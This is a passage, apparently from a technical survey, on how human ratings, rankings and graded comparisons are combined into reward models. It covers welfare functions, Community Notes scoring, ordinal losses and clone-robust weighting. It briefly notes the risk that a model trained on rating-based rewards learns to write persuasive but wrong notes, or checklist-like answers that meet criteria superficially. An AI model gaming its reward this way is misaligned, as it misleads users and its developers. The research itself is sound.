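Here uᵢ is the satisfaction of person i, and α sets how much extra weight dissatisfied people get. With α = 0, W is the mean, which is the utilitarian count. As α grows, W approaches the lowest individual score, a count associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by its worst-off members. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the n-th root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

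Among A, B and C, B has both the highest mean, 4.4, and the highest minimum score, 4. Suppose four annotators give another response, D, a score of 5 and one gives it a 3.

| α | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 3.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 4.32 | 4.29 |
| Infinite (lowest score) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

D wins under the utilitarian count and B wins under the worst-off count, with the switch between α = 2 and α = 3. At intermediate values of α, the result also depends on where the scale starts. At α = 2, D beats B on a scale of 1 to 5, but they tie if the developer numbers the same five steps from 0 to 4. A developer who uses an intermediate value therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero as well as comparable steps.

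Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a language model to write statements on political questions that people with different opinions could accept. Participants in the United Kingdom worked in groups of four or five. Each wrote an opinion, the model drafted statements, and everyone rated how much they agreed with each draft on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned each person's six ratings into 15 pairs, dropped the ties, and trained a reward model on the rest to predict which statements a person would prefer, given that person's written opinion. For a new question, the language model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model scored each draft for each member of the group, and the researchers used a welfare function of these scores to choose one.

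Turning ratings into pairs discards the overall level of each person's ratings, which the worst-off count needs. The pairs show only which statements each person prefers, so adding a constant to all of one person's predicted scores would fit them equally well. The constant doesn't affect which of two drafts has the higher mean score, but it can change who counts as worst off. The researchers assumed that predicted scores were comparable between people, but nothing in the pairs trained the reward model to make them so.

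More than 70% of the time, the utilitarian version's statements beat those of models that had only instructions or a few examples. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. In groups that had started out divided, it found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with for 41% of questions. But the researchers found no reliable difference between utilitarian, worst-off and product counts in either the average rating or the lowest one.

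They point out that the utilitarian choices had already raised the lowest rating in the group. The arbitrary constants may be another reason, and 16 drafts by one model may rarely include one that most people like a great deal but one person dislikes. The result is therefore weak evidence that the welfare function doesn't matter. The Habermas Machine, built later at the same laboratory, counted predicted rankings instead, so it didn't have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

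### Scoring criteria as well as responses

Annotators can also score the reasons for preferring a response. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt they ranked four responses, explained their choices, and rated criteria that a good answer might meet. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

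The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, partly by reading the answers and partly by having a language model look for patterns. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. No participants voted on the proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that the final wording may not match what the participants meant.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria from this study and a way to count them. Participants had rated six supplied criteria for each prompt from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). They could also write criteria of their own, which nobody else saw or rated. After cleaning, the data set had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Every criterion that a response meets adds this amount to its score:

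mean rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated the criterion)

The total is then divided by the highest total that any response could achieve.

The fourth root is a compromise between averaging the ratings and adding them up. Suppose 16 people give a supplied criterion a mean rating of 5, and one person writes a second criterion and rates it 10. Averaging would give the second criterion twice the weight of the first, while adding would give the first eight times the weight of the second, 80 to 10. The formula weights them equally, because the fourth root of 16 is 2 and 5 × 2 = 10 × 1. Each of the 16 people then has an eighth as much influence per point as the person who wrote the second criterion, which is a large advantage for anyone who writes their own. If several people separately write the same criterion, the full version counts it several times.

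The mean rating also hides disagreement. If half the participants rate "take a clear position" at 10 and the other half rate it at −10, the criterion adds nothing to any response's score, the same as if everyone had rated it 0. A shorter version, CoVal-core, merges similar criteria and keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible with each other. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. This is easier to interpret, but by design it favours the group's dominant views.

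To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a pool of 140. In individual comparisons, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged each response's position across people's rankings, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Scores based on the full criteria matched this order on 75% of pairs, and scores based on the core criteria matched it on 76%. Matching a crowd is easier than matching one person, because averaging removes much of the disagreement that no single score could predict.

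The scores did worse on the original four responses, matching the crowd order on 61% of pairs (58% for the core version), even though the participants had written their criteria after seeing those responses. The three responses in the test were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, one using the criteria and one aimed at general helpfulness. If people liked the rewrites better, the order may have been easier to predict, so the 75% may overstate how well the method would do on an arbitrary set of responses.

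Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare five models from the GPT-5 family. The versions that reason before answering scored higher than their chat counterparts, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Readers can trace these differences to individual criteria. When a parent asked for help talking with a child about the family's beliefs about being gay, the chat version of GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria and the reasoning version met all four. One criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. A reader who thinks this criterion is inappropriate can remove it and count again. The reasoning version still scores higher, meeting all three remaining criteria while the chat version meets two.

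A ranking does not allow this kind of check. But training on the score could reward long, checklist-like answers that meet many criteria superficially. The researchers therefore recommend the score mainly for diagnosis, research and controlled training experiments.

### Agreement across groups

A model can also learn from principles that people have voted on. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals. Polis, the online platform that ran the vote, grouped participants by how similarly they had voted, which produced two groups.

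The researchers then ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. Everybody in group 1 agrees with one statement, but only 40% of group 2 does. Another statement has 86% support in both groups. Ordinary approval voting would put the first statement ahead, by 88% to 86%. Group-aware consensus multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which puts the second ahead, by 0.74 to 0.40. This product ranks statements in the same order as the welfare function with α = 1, with each group counting as one person. The smaller group therefore has as much weight as the larger one. A "pass" counts against a statement just as a "disagree" does.

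Consensus also depends on the number of groups. A third group with 86% support would lower the second statement's consensus from 0.74 to 0.64, even though all the groups support it equally. A cut-off that suits two groups would therefore be too strict for five.

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the set of principles Anthropic was already using, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then applied these instructions to pairs of responses, and its choices trained the final system. A principle that barely made the cut-off had the same weight as one with nearly unanimous support. The researchers mention weighting principles by consensus as an alternative.

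The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's principles. About half the ideas in those principles and the public's overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. This shows that a developer can train a usable model on principles that people chose by vote, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely the model followed them.

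### Support across camps in Community Notes

The social network X uses a more elaborate count to decide which Community Notes to show. These are short corrections or explanations that volunteers write for misleading posts and that other volunteers rate "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

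rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the user's own leniency. The *factors* fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score is iₙ, the part of its appeal that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. The fitting procedure infers the factors from past ratings, without anyone labeling the users or notes in advance. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that a user's factor closely follows political leaning.

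The running example shows the effect. Suppose the fit places the three annotators who prefer A and the two who prefer B at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response, iₙ is then the midpoint between the two camps' scores:

A: (5 + 1) / 2 = 3
B: (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5
C: (1 + 3) / 2 = 2

B wins, and it would still win if A's supporters were 95% of the annotators, even though the mean would then favour A by 4.8 to 4.05. Like group-aware consensus, this method makes it hard for a large camp to win by numbers alone, but it uses a continuous scale of viewpoints, so it does not need to sort people into groups.

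The actual fit also includes a penalty that pulls iₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings, much as partial pooling pulls an annotator's estimated leniency towards the average. Li and Bakker show how much this can matter. Over three months they ran an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a smaller advantage towards both extremes. Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, against 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually appeared later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. A developer who rewarded a system for reaching "helpful" status would therefore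 partly be rewarding speed.

### Community Notes as a training signal

Li, De and colleagues proposed using the helpfulness score as a reward, a method they called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note, and the usual formula would turn those predictions into iₙ. The language model would then learn to write notes with a high iₙ. Ordinary reward-model training pools everyone's judgements at the start, whereas this method would keep the viewpoints separate until the formula calculates the score.

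The same paper warns that a system trained this way could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, because helpfulness ratings are an imperfect guide to accuracy. It could also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. As one remedy, the researchers suggest giving extra reward for notes that try something new.

By 2026 X was training models on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the language model Grok that learned from what people had found helpful, and another that learned to predict whether a note would reach "helpful" status. Both are part of the Community Writer, a system that drafts several notes for a post, filters out weak ones, and submits the rest for people to rate. In four weeks of June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52%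 of those that reached "helpful" status, while using only 22% of the ratings.

These figures cover the whole system, including a general-purpose Grok model that also writes notes and a program that can delete an unpromising note after as few as three ratings, so they do not show how much the training on ratings contributed. Miller and colleagues measured success by ratings and views and did not check whether the notes were true, so the warning about persuasive errors remains untested. X uses predicted ratings only to choose which notes the system submits. Human raters from different camps still decide which ones the public sees, a safeguard that most AI training lacks.

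## Fitting a reward model to scores and graded comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner of each comparison. A developer who has collected scores, or asked annotators how much better the winner was, can fit the reward model to that data instead. The choice of loss then affects how much weight a strong opinion gets relative to a mild one.

### Regression on scores

The simplest method is *regression*. The network's reward for a response is its prediction of the score, and training minimises the squared error, (reward − score)². When several annotators have scored the same response, the reward with the smallest total error is the mean of their scores. A reward model that fitted the running example perfectly would therefore put B first, as score voting does.

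*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker Nvidia, used regression to train a reward model. At least three annotators graded each of about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the model learned to predict all five grades. To get a single reward, the researchers added up 0.65 × helpfulness, 0.8 × correctness and 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark, so the annotators had no say in how much correctness should count relative to coherence.

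Squared error treats grades as equally spaced. If one response gets two 3s and another gets a 2 and a 4, regression gives both a reward of 3. That is right only if the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 are worth the same. The assumption does little harm in the running example, since A would overtake B only if the step from 4 to 5 were worth more than six times as much as each of the other steps.

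Filtering the scores before the fit can matter more. When the first three annotators disagreed strongly about a response, Wang and colleagues collected two more scores and kept only the three closest together. Applied to all five scores in the running example, that rule keeps 5, 5, 5 for A and 4, 4, 4 for B. A now wins because the rule dropped the two annotators who gave it the lowest possible score. The researchers' various checks removed about half of all annotations and raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79. Dropping outlying scores is sensible if they are mistakes, but otherwise it imposes majority rule before the fitting starts.

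Regression keeps the main advantage of scores, their comparability across prompts, while Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on a benchmark, and a reward of −15 meant little on its own. A regression model's predictions stay close to the original scale, so a developer can discard every response with a predicted grade below 3. Comparisons may gain some of this advantage if they pair responses to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, although a reward model made the comparisons instead of human annotators.

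### Margins, weights and soft labels

In a graded comparison, the annotator picks a winner and says how much better it is. Let d be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The plain loss is −log σ(d), and developers have changed it in three ways to include the grade:

Margin: −log σ(d − m)

Weighted: −w · log σ(d)

Soft label: −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, introduced the margin m, which requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the weighted loss, with w = 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better", so a "much better" comparison has the same effect as if it were entered three times. A soft label treats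 the grade as a probability p that the chosen response is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades.

The table shows the losses for a pair in which the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin (m = 1 or 3) | 0.69 | 2.13 |
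| Weighted (w = 1 or 3) | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Soft label (p = 0.75 or 0.95) | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The margin loss and the weighted loss always fall as the gap widens. The soft-label loss is lowest when the gap equals log [p / (1 − p)], which is 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "much better". Of the three, only the soft-label loss can therefore train a reward model to narrow a gap that is too wide.

The differences matter most when annotators disagree. On a graded form, three of the five annotators in the running example call A slightly better than B, and two call B much better than A. Fitting each loss to that pair alone, with the settings in the table, gives these results:

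| Loss | Response with the higher reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | 0.41 |
| Margin | A | 0.40 |
| Weighted | B | 0.69 |
| Soft label | B | 0.12 |

The weighted loss gives A's supporters a total weight of 3 × 1 = 3 and B's supporters 2 × 3 = 6. It works like score voting, with the grade in place of the gap between two scores. Soft labels average the probabilities, which gives A a probability of (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.47. If "slightly better" stood for 0.80 instead of 0.75, A and B would tie, so the winner depends on a number the developer picked by hand.

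The margin loss keeps A ahead because it limits each comparison's influence on the gap, however strong the grade. But large margins can exaggerate a narrow majority. If all five annotators said "much better" but still split three to two, A's lead would grow from 0.41 to 2.3. With β = 0.1, a system that started out writing both responses equally often would end up writing A about 12 billion times as often as B, instead of 58 times. *Llama 2* reports more extreme reward scores when margins are large, which fits this calculation.

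Grades contain information about how predictable a choice is. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of annotators' choices when they called one response significantly better, but 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Adding a margin helped mainly on pairs that were already easy to separate. For ambiguous pairs, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin helped slightly to tell similar responses apart, while soft labels did not.

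### Scores against comparisons on the same responses

Until October 2024, nobody had published data that allowed a fair test of regression against Bradley-Terry, because scores and comparisons came from different collections. *HelpSteer2-Preference* made a fair test possible by adding graded comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses. Annotators scored both responses to a prompt, then compared them on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The averaged comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores.

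The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five grades | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted | 92.7 |
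| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

They concluded that the choice between scores and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of preference. The differences are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, so the order of the top few is uncertain. The gain from combining the methods is more informative. The combined method reached only 92.9 when they replaced the new comparisons with ones derived from the old scores, so annotators evidently added information by comparing the responses directly.

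These results come from heavily filtered data. The researchers again kept the three closest answers for each pair, then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average was near zero. In the running example, this would leave three votes for "A slightly better" and discard the two strong objections, which no loss function could then recover.

Later work has not directly repeated this comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, published the following month, found that reward models trained as ordinary classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry ones on two data sets, though those classifiers were not regression models fitted to grades. Afsharrad and colleagues compared losses for graded comparisons but did not include a regression model.

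### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to decide how far apart the grades are. *Ordinal regression* needs only the order of the grades and estimates the distances between them from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues applied this long-established statistical method to reward models.

Let d now be the reward of A minus the reward of B, whichever of them the annotator prefers. The method places thresholds along the range of possible values of d, dividing it into one band for each grade. The probability of a grade is

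P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The lowest band has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. The highest band has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

Afsharrad and colleagues tried two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(the grade the annotator gave). The second is the *all-threshold loss*, which treats each threshold ζ as a separate yes-or-no question about whether d is on the correct side. It adds −log σ(d − ζ) for every threshold below the annotator's grade and −log σ(ζ − d) for every threshold above it. The table shows both losses for d = 1 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.

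| Annotator's grade | Probability | Negative log-likelihood | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 4.7% | 3.05 | 6.04 |
| B slightly better | 13.5% | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| About equal | 19.5% | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| A slightly better | 35.4% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| A much better | 26.9% | 1.31 | 2.04 |

Under this model, "A slightly better" is evidence both that A is ahead and that its lead is small. So in the running example, if the form has no tie option and the thresholds are symmetrical, minimizing the negative log-likelihood puts B ahead of A wherever the threshold between "slightly" and "much" falls. With that threshold at 2, B leads by 0.50.

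The fit may have no finite solution, as with unanimous comparisons under Bradley-Terry. If all pairs already fall in the correct bands, doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps them there and makes the model more confident. In the table, doubling would raise the probability of "A slightly better" from 35% to 61%. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. λ is an arbitrary setting, although they present the method as having none. Its best value varied between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and data, and λ influences the scale of the rewards.

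### How well learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two data sets and tested them on two benchmarks, for 12 settings in all. Negative log-likelihood with symmetrical thresholds had the best average score in seven of them. Averaged over all 12, it scored 71.1%, against 69.4% for the weighted loss, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. With one model, it scored 84.3% against 80.2% for the margin loss, but with another it scored 76.8% against 80.7% for soft labels. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

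The learned thresholds also let the reward model predict grades. On validation data from HelpSteer3, a later data set, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one step about 85% of the time. On a test set from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Coming within one step is fairly easy, since there are only seven grades and many pairs are close. Given the mix of grades in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, always guessing "about equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one step 55% of the time. The model beats that guess, though only modestly on HelpSteer2. Fitting thresholds to margin, weighted or soft-label models that were already trained gave worse results than the guess, with at most 48.7% of predictions within one step.

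Two other findings need more caution. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for plain Bradley-Terry, and its average error was 87% smaller. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the smaller average error is weaker evidence, because the penalty on thresholds also shrinks the rewards, which would make every gap smaller, including the mistaken ones. The researchers also concluded that the thresholds absorb systematic bias, because performance barely changed when they moved every label one step up or down at random. Those random moves are noise, so the experiment did not test a bias that pushes labels one way, such as a shared preference for longer responses.

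### When finer grades reduce error

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, proved that finer grades can reduce the error caused by limited data. Their proof treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1 and assumes that the grades for a pair of responses average to the share of the population that prefers the first one.

Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. If annotators can only answer 1 or 0, they answer 1 in 80% of cases, and the variance is 0.16. If they can also choose a tie, worth 0.5, they could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With five evenly spaced options, it can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues showed that, under their assumption, finer grades never increase a reward model's tendency to fit random noise (its *Rademacher complexity*) and should usually reduce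 it.

They tested this with labels simulated by a large reward model. On RewardBench, a small Llama model scored 76.7% with two grades, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model scored 82.4% with two grades and 85.8% with either three or five. Nearly all the gain came from adding the third grade, a tie. Reward models trained on ties alone learned nothing useful, since they could fit the data by giving every response the same reward.

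Real annotators may not meet the assumption. In the running example, 60% prefer A to B, but the five grades average 0.45 if "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and "much better" as 1, because the annotators reported how strongly they felt, not how many people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. That would bring the answers closer to the assumption, but annotators would have to guess other people's opinions, and their answers would no longer show that two of them strongly object to A.

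### Ratings as an order in control tasks

Ratings of single responses can also supply an order without any assumption about the distance between ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do this in R4, a method for teaching simulated robots. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". In each training step, R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and computes the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two clips swap places, so R4 uses a smooth approximation that changes gradually during training.

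Kharyal and colleagues proved that the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every clip above all lower-rated clips. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and that the reward model can represent the person's true reward. It does not identify which of these functions is the true one, so the distances between classes remain unknown.

In tests with simulated feedback, R4 learned faster than one earlier rating method and three comparison methods in three of six tasks, and reached higher final performance in four. Eight people then gave 100 ratings each for one or both of two tasks. They chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 still outperformed the earlier rating method on both tasks. Participants rated their workload at about 2 out of 7. The human study did not include comparisons, so it gives no evidence that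 people teach better by rating than by comparing. It also trained separate reward models for each participant. Pooling ratings from someone who uses 4 classes with ratings from someone who uses 12 would bring back the problem of people using scales differently, which R4 does not address.

### When the extra grades are worth collecting

Asking people how much better one response is than another makes most sense when only one or two people judge each pair. Their grades can show which pairs are close, which a developer could otherwise learn only by collecting many votes. With 20 votes per pair, the split already shows this, and grades mainly add how strongly people feel.

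A tie and two strengths in each direction are probably enough, since Liu and colleagues gained little from options beyond the third. Even these grades are wasted if training ignores them. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded every comparison with a lower grade. Asking people only whether one response was clearly better would have served the same purpose.

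The developer also needs to decide whether strong feelings should count for more. If they should, the weighted and ordinal losses are reasonable choices, as long as filtering has not already removed the minority who feel strongly. If each person should have an equal vote, grades are still useful for finding close pairs but should not give anyone extra weight. Under the weighted loss, an annotator who calls every difference "much better" has three times the influence of one who always says "slightly better", so it is worth checking how often each person uses the top grade. The developer can see whose opinions the grades have strengthened by fitting the reward model once with the grades and once without them, then reading the pairs on which the winner changes.

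## Errors that the counting adds

Even if every annotator answers honestly and makes no mistakes, combining the ballots can introduce errors. For example, listing the same answer twice on the ballot can change which answer wins.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose the five annotators also rank A′, a copy of A with one clumsy sentence. Everyone puts it just below A, so three ballots are now A, A′, B, C and two are B, C, A, A′. The Borda scores become:

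A: 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11
B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9
A′: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4

B led A by 7 points to 6 before the copy of A was added, and now A leads by 11 to 9. A gains five points because all five annotators rank it above its copy, while B gains only two because only two annotators rank it above the copy. A reward model fitted to these rankings would also switch from scoring B highest to scoring A highest, because its scores follow the Borda order.

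Adding a copy of a losing response also affects the scores, because every other response's record against that kind of answer then counts for more. A copy of C placed just below C would give five points to B, which everyone prefers to C, but only three to A, so B's lead over A would grow from one point to three.

Some rules, such as the Schulze method, resist this weakness. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. If three of the five annotators preferred A′ to A, the lottery would always pick A′ instead of A. This does little harm because the two answers are almost the same.

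A language model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings, orders and lengths. A developer can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues argue that the number of versions of an answer therefore reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people want. They base this on how the models generate text and do not measure how common the problem is. Training could plausibly make the problem worse, because a system that has learned to favour an answer will produce more versions of it for the next round of comparisons.

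### Giving copies less weight

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* sets a test for fitting methods. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, adding it should barely change the rewards of the existing responses, and the two similar responses should get nearly the same reward. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test, so the paper proposes a weighted loss that passes it.

The method represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. The method multiplies the loss on each pair by the weights of both responses. The paper illustrates the weights with three responses at three corners of a square, then adds a fourth close to one of them.

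| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone.

With these weights, the fitted rewards follow a weighted win rate, in which each opponent counts according to its weight. In the running example, let A, B and C have a third each, and let A and A′ split A's third equally. Counting a response's contest with itself as half a win gives these results:

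| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A′ | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| With A′, if everyone ranks it below A | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| With A′, if everyone calls it a tie with A | 56.7% | 63.3% |

The repair fails when everyone ranks A′ below A. The proof assumes that people are nearly indifferent between a response and its near-copy, and that their choices therefore split almost evenly. If five annotators all notice the same clumsy sentence in A′ and have to choose, they will all choose A, which violates that assumption. This is another reason to let annotators record ties.

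In the paper's one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those about art overtook them once the data included extra near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The researchers chose a case in which duplicates cause problems, and caution that real answers may not fall into such distinct groups.

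The weights are only as good as the measure of similarity. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in the space, although no annotator would treat them as copies. A response far from all the others gets a large weight because it is the nearest response to a large region, even if most of that region corresponds to nothing anyone would write. The developer must also choose the boundaries of the space.

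It is also debatable whether copies should count for nothing. The weighted loss approximates a comparison with every possible response, whereas the ordinary loss compares a response with those the system tends to write. A developer might reasonably care more about the second comparison, but then the mix of responses should match the system's real output and not depend on how somebody filtered the data.

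### Overruling a unanimous preference

Real reward models can reverse a preference that everybody shares, because the same parameters determine every response's reward. A model that could set each response's reward independently would follow the Borda order, which never reverses a shared preference.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for linear reward models. A linear model describes each response by a fixed list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and adds up the results. Developers can build one by freezing a language model's internal representation of a text and training only a final layer. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of others.

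The simplest example needs only one annotator and comes from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In the version below, each response has two features. The annotator gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so the true order is Z, X, Y. The reward model learns its own two weights from the three comparisons, but the squares of those weights must add up to 1. The best-fitting weights are about 0.998 for the first feature and 0.055 for the second.

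| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| X | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks Y above X, although the only annotator prefers X. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Z differs greatly from X and Y, mainly in the first feature, so using nearly the whole budget on that feature lets the model predict two of the three comparisons with high confidence. Ranking X and Y correctly would reduce the loss by much less because they differ so little.

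With several annotators, the weights stay small even if no one imposes a limit, because when people disagree about a pair, a large gap between its rewards increases the loss whichever response is ahead. The original proof by Ge and colleagues uses two camps that rank six responses in nearly opposite orders. Three of the six are near-copies of the others, and both camps prefer one of these copies to its original. The fit mostly reflects a compromise between the camps, and the tiny difference on which they agree has too little influence for that pair to be ranked correctly.

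Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair does not solve this, because Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule based on those choices alone can always respect unanimous preferences if the ranking has to come from a linear reward. Their solution builds the ranking from the top. It considers responses in order of their Copeland scores and places one next only if some linear reward could produce the resulting ranking without reversing a unanimous preference. This method respects unanimous preferences, and it also respects majority preferences whenever a linear reward can match all of them. However, it assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's own ranking, and it replaces the usual training method.

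### Whether a bigger model would help

The same failure can occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on their parameters. Two features and three annotators are enough in both cases.

The proof's counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, though. For polynomials of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. For a network 100 units wide, it uses about 1.5 million responses to the same prompt, all in carefully chosen positions. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but the proof gives little reason to expect one to occur by chance in a real data set. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper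 networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

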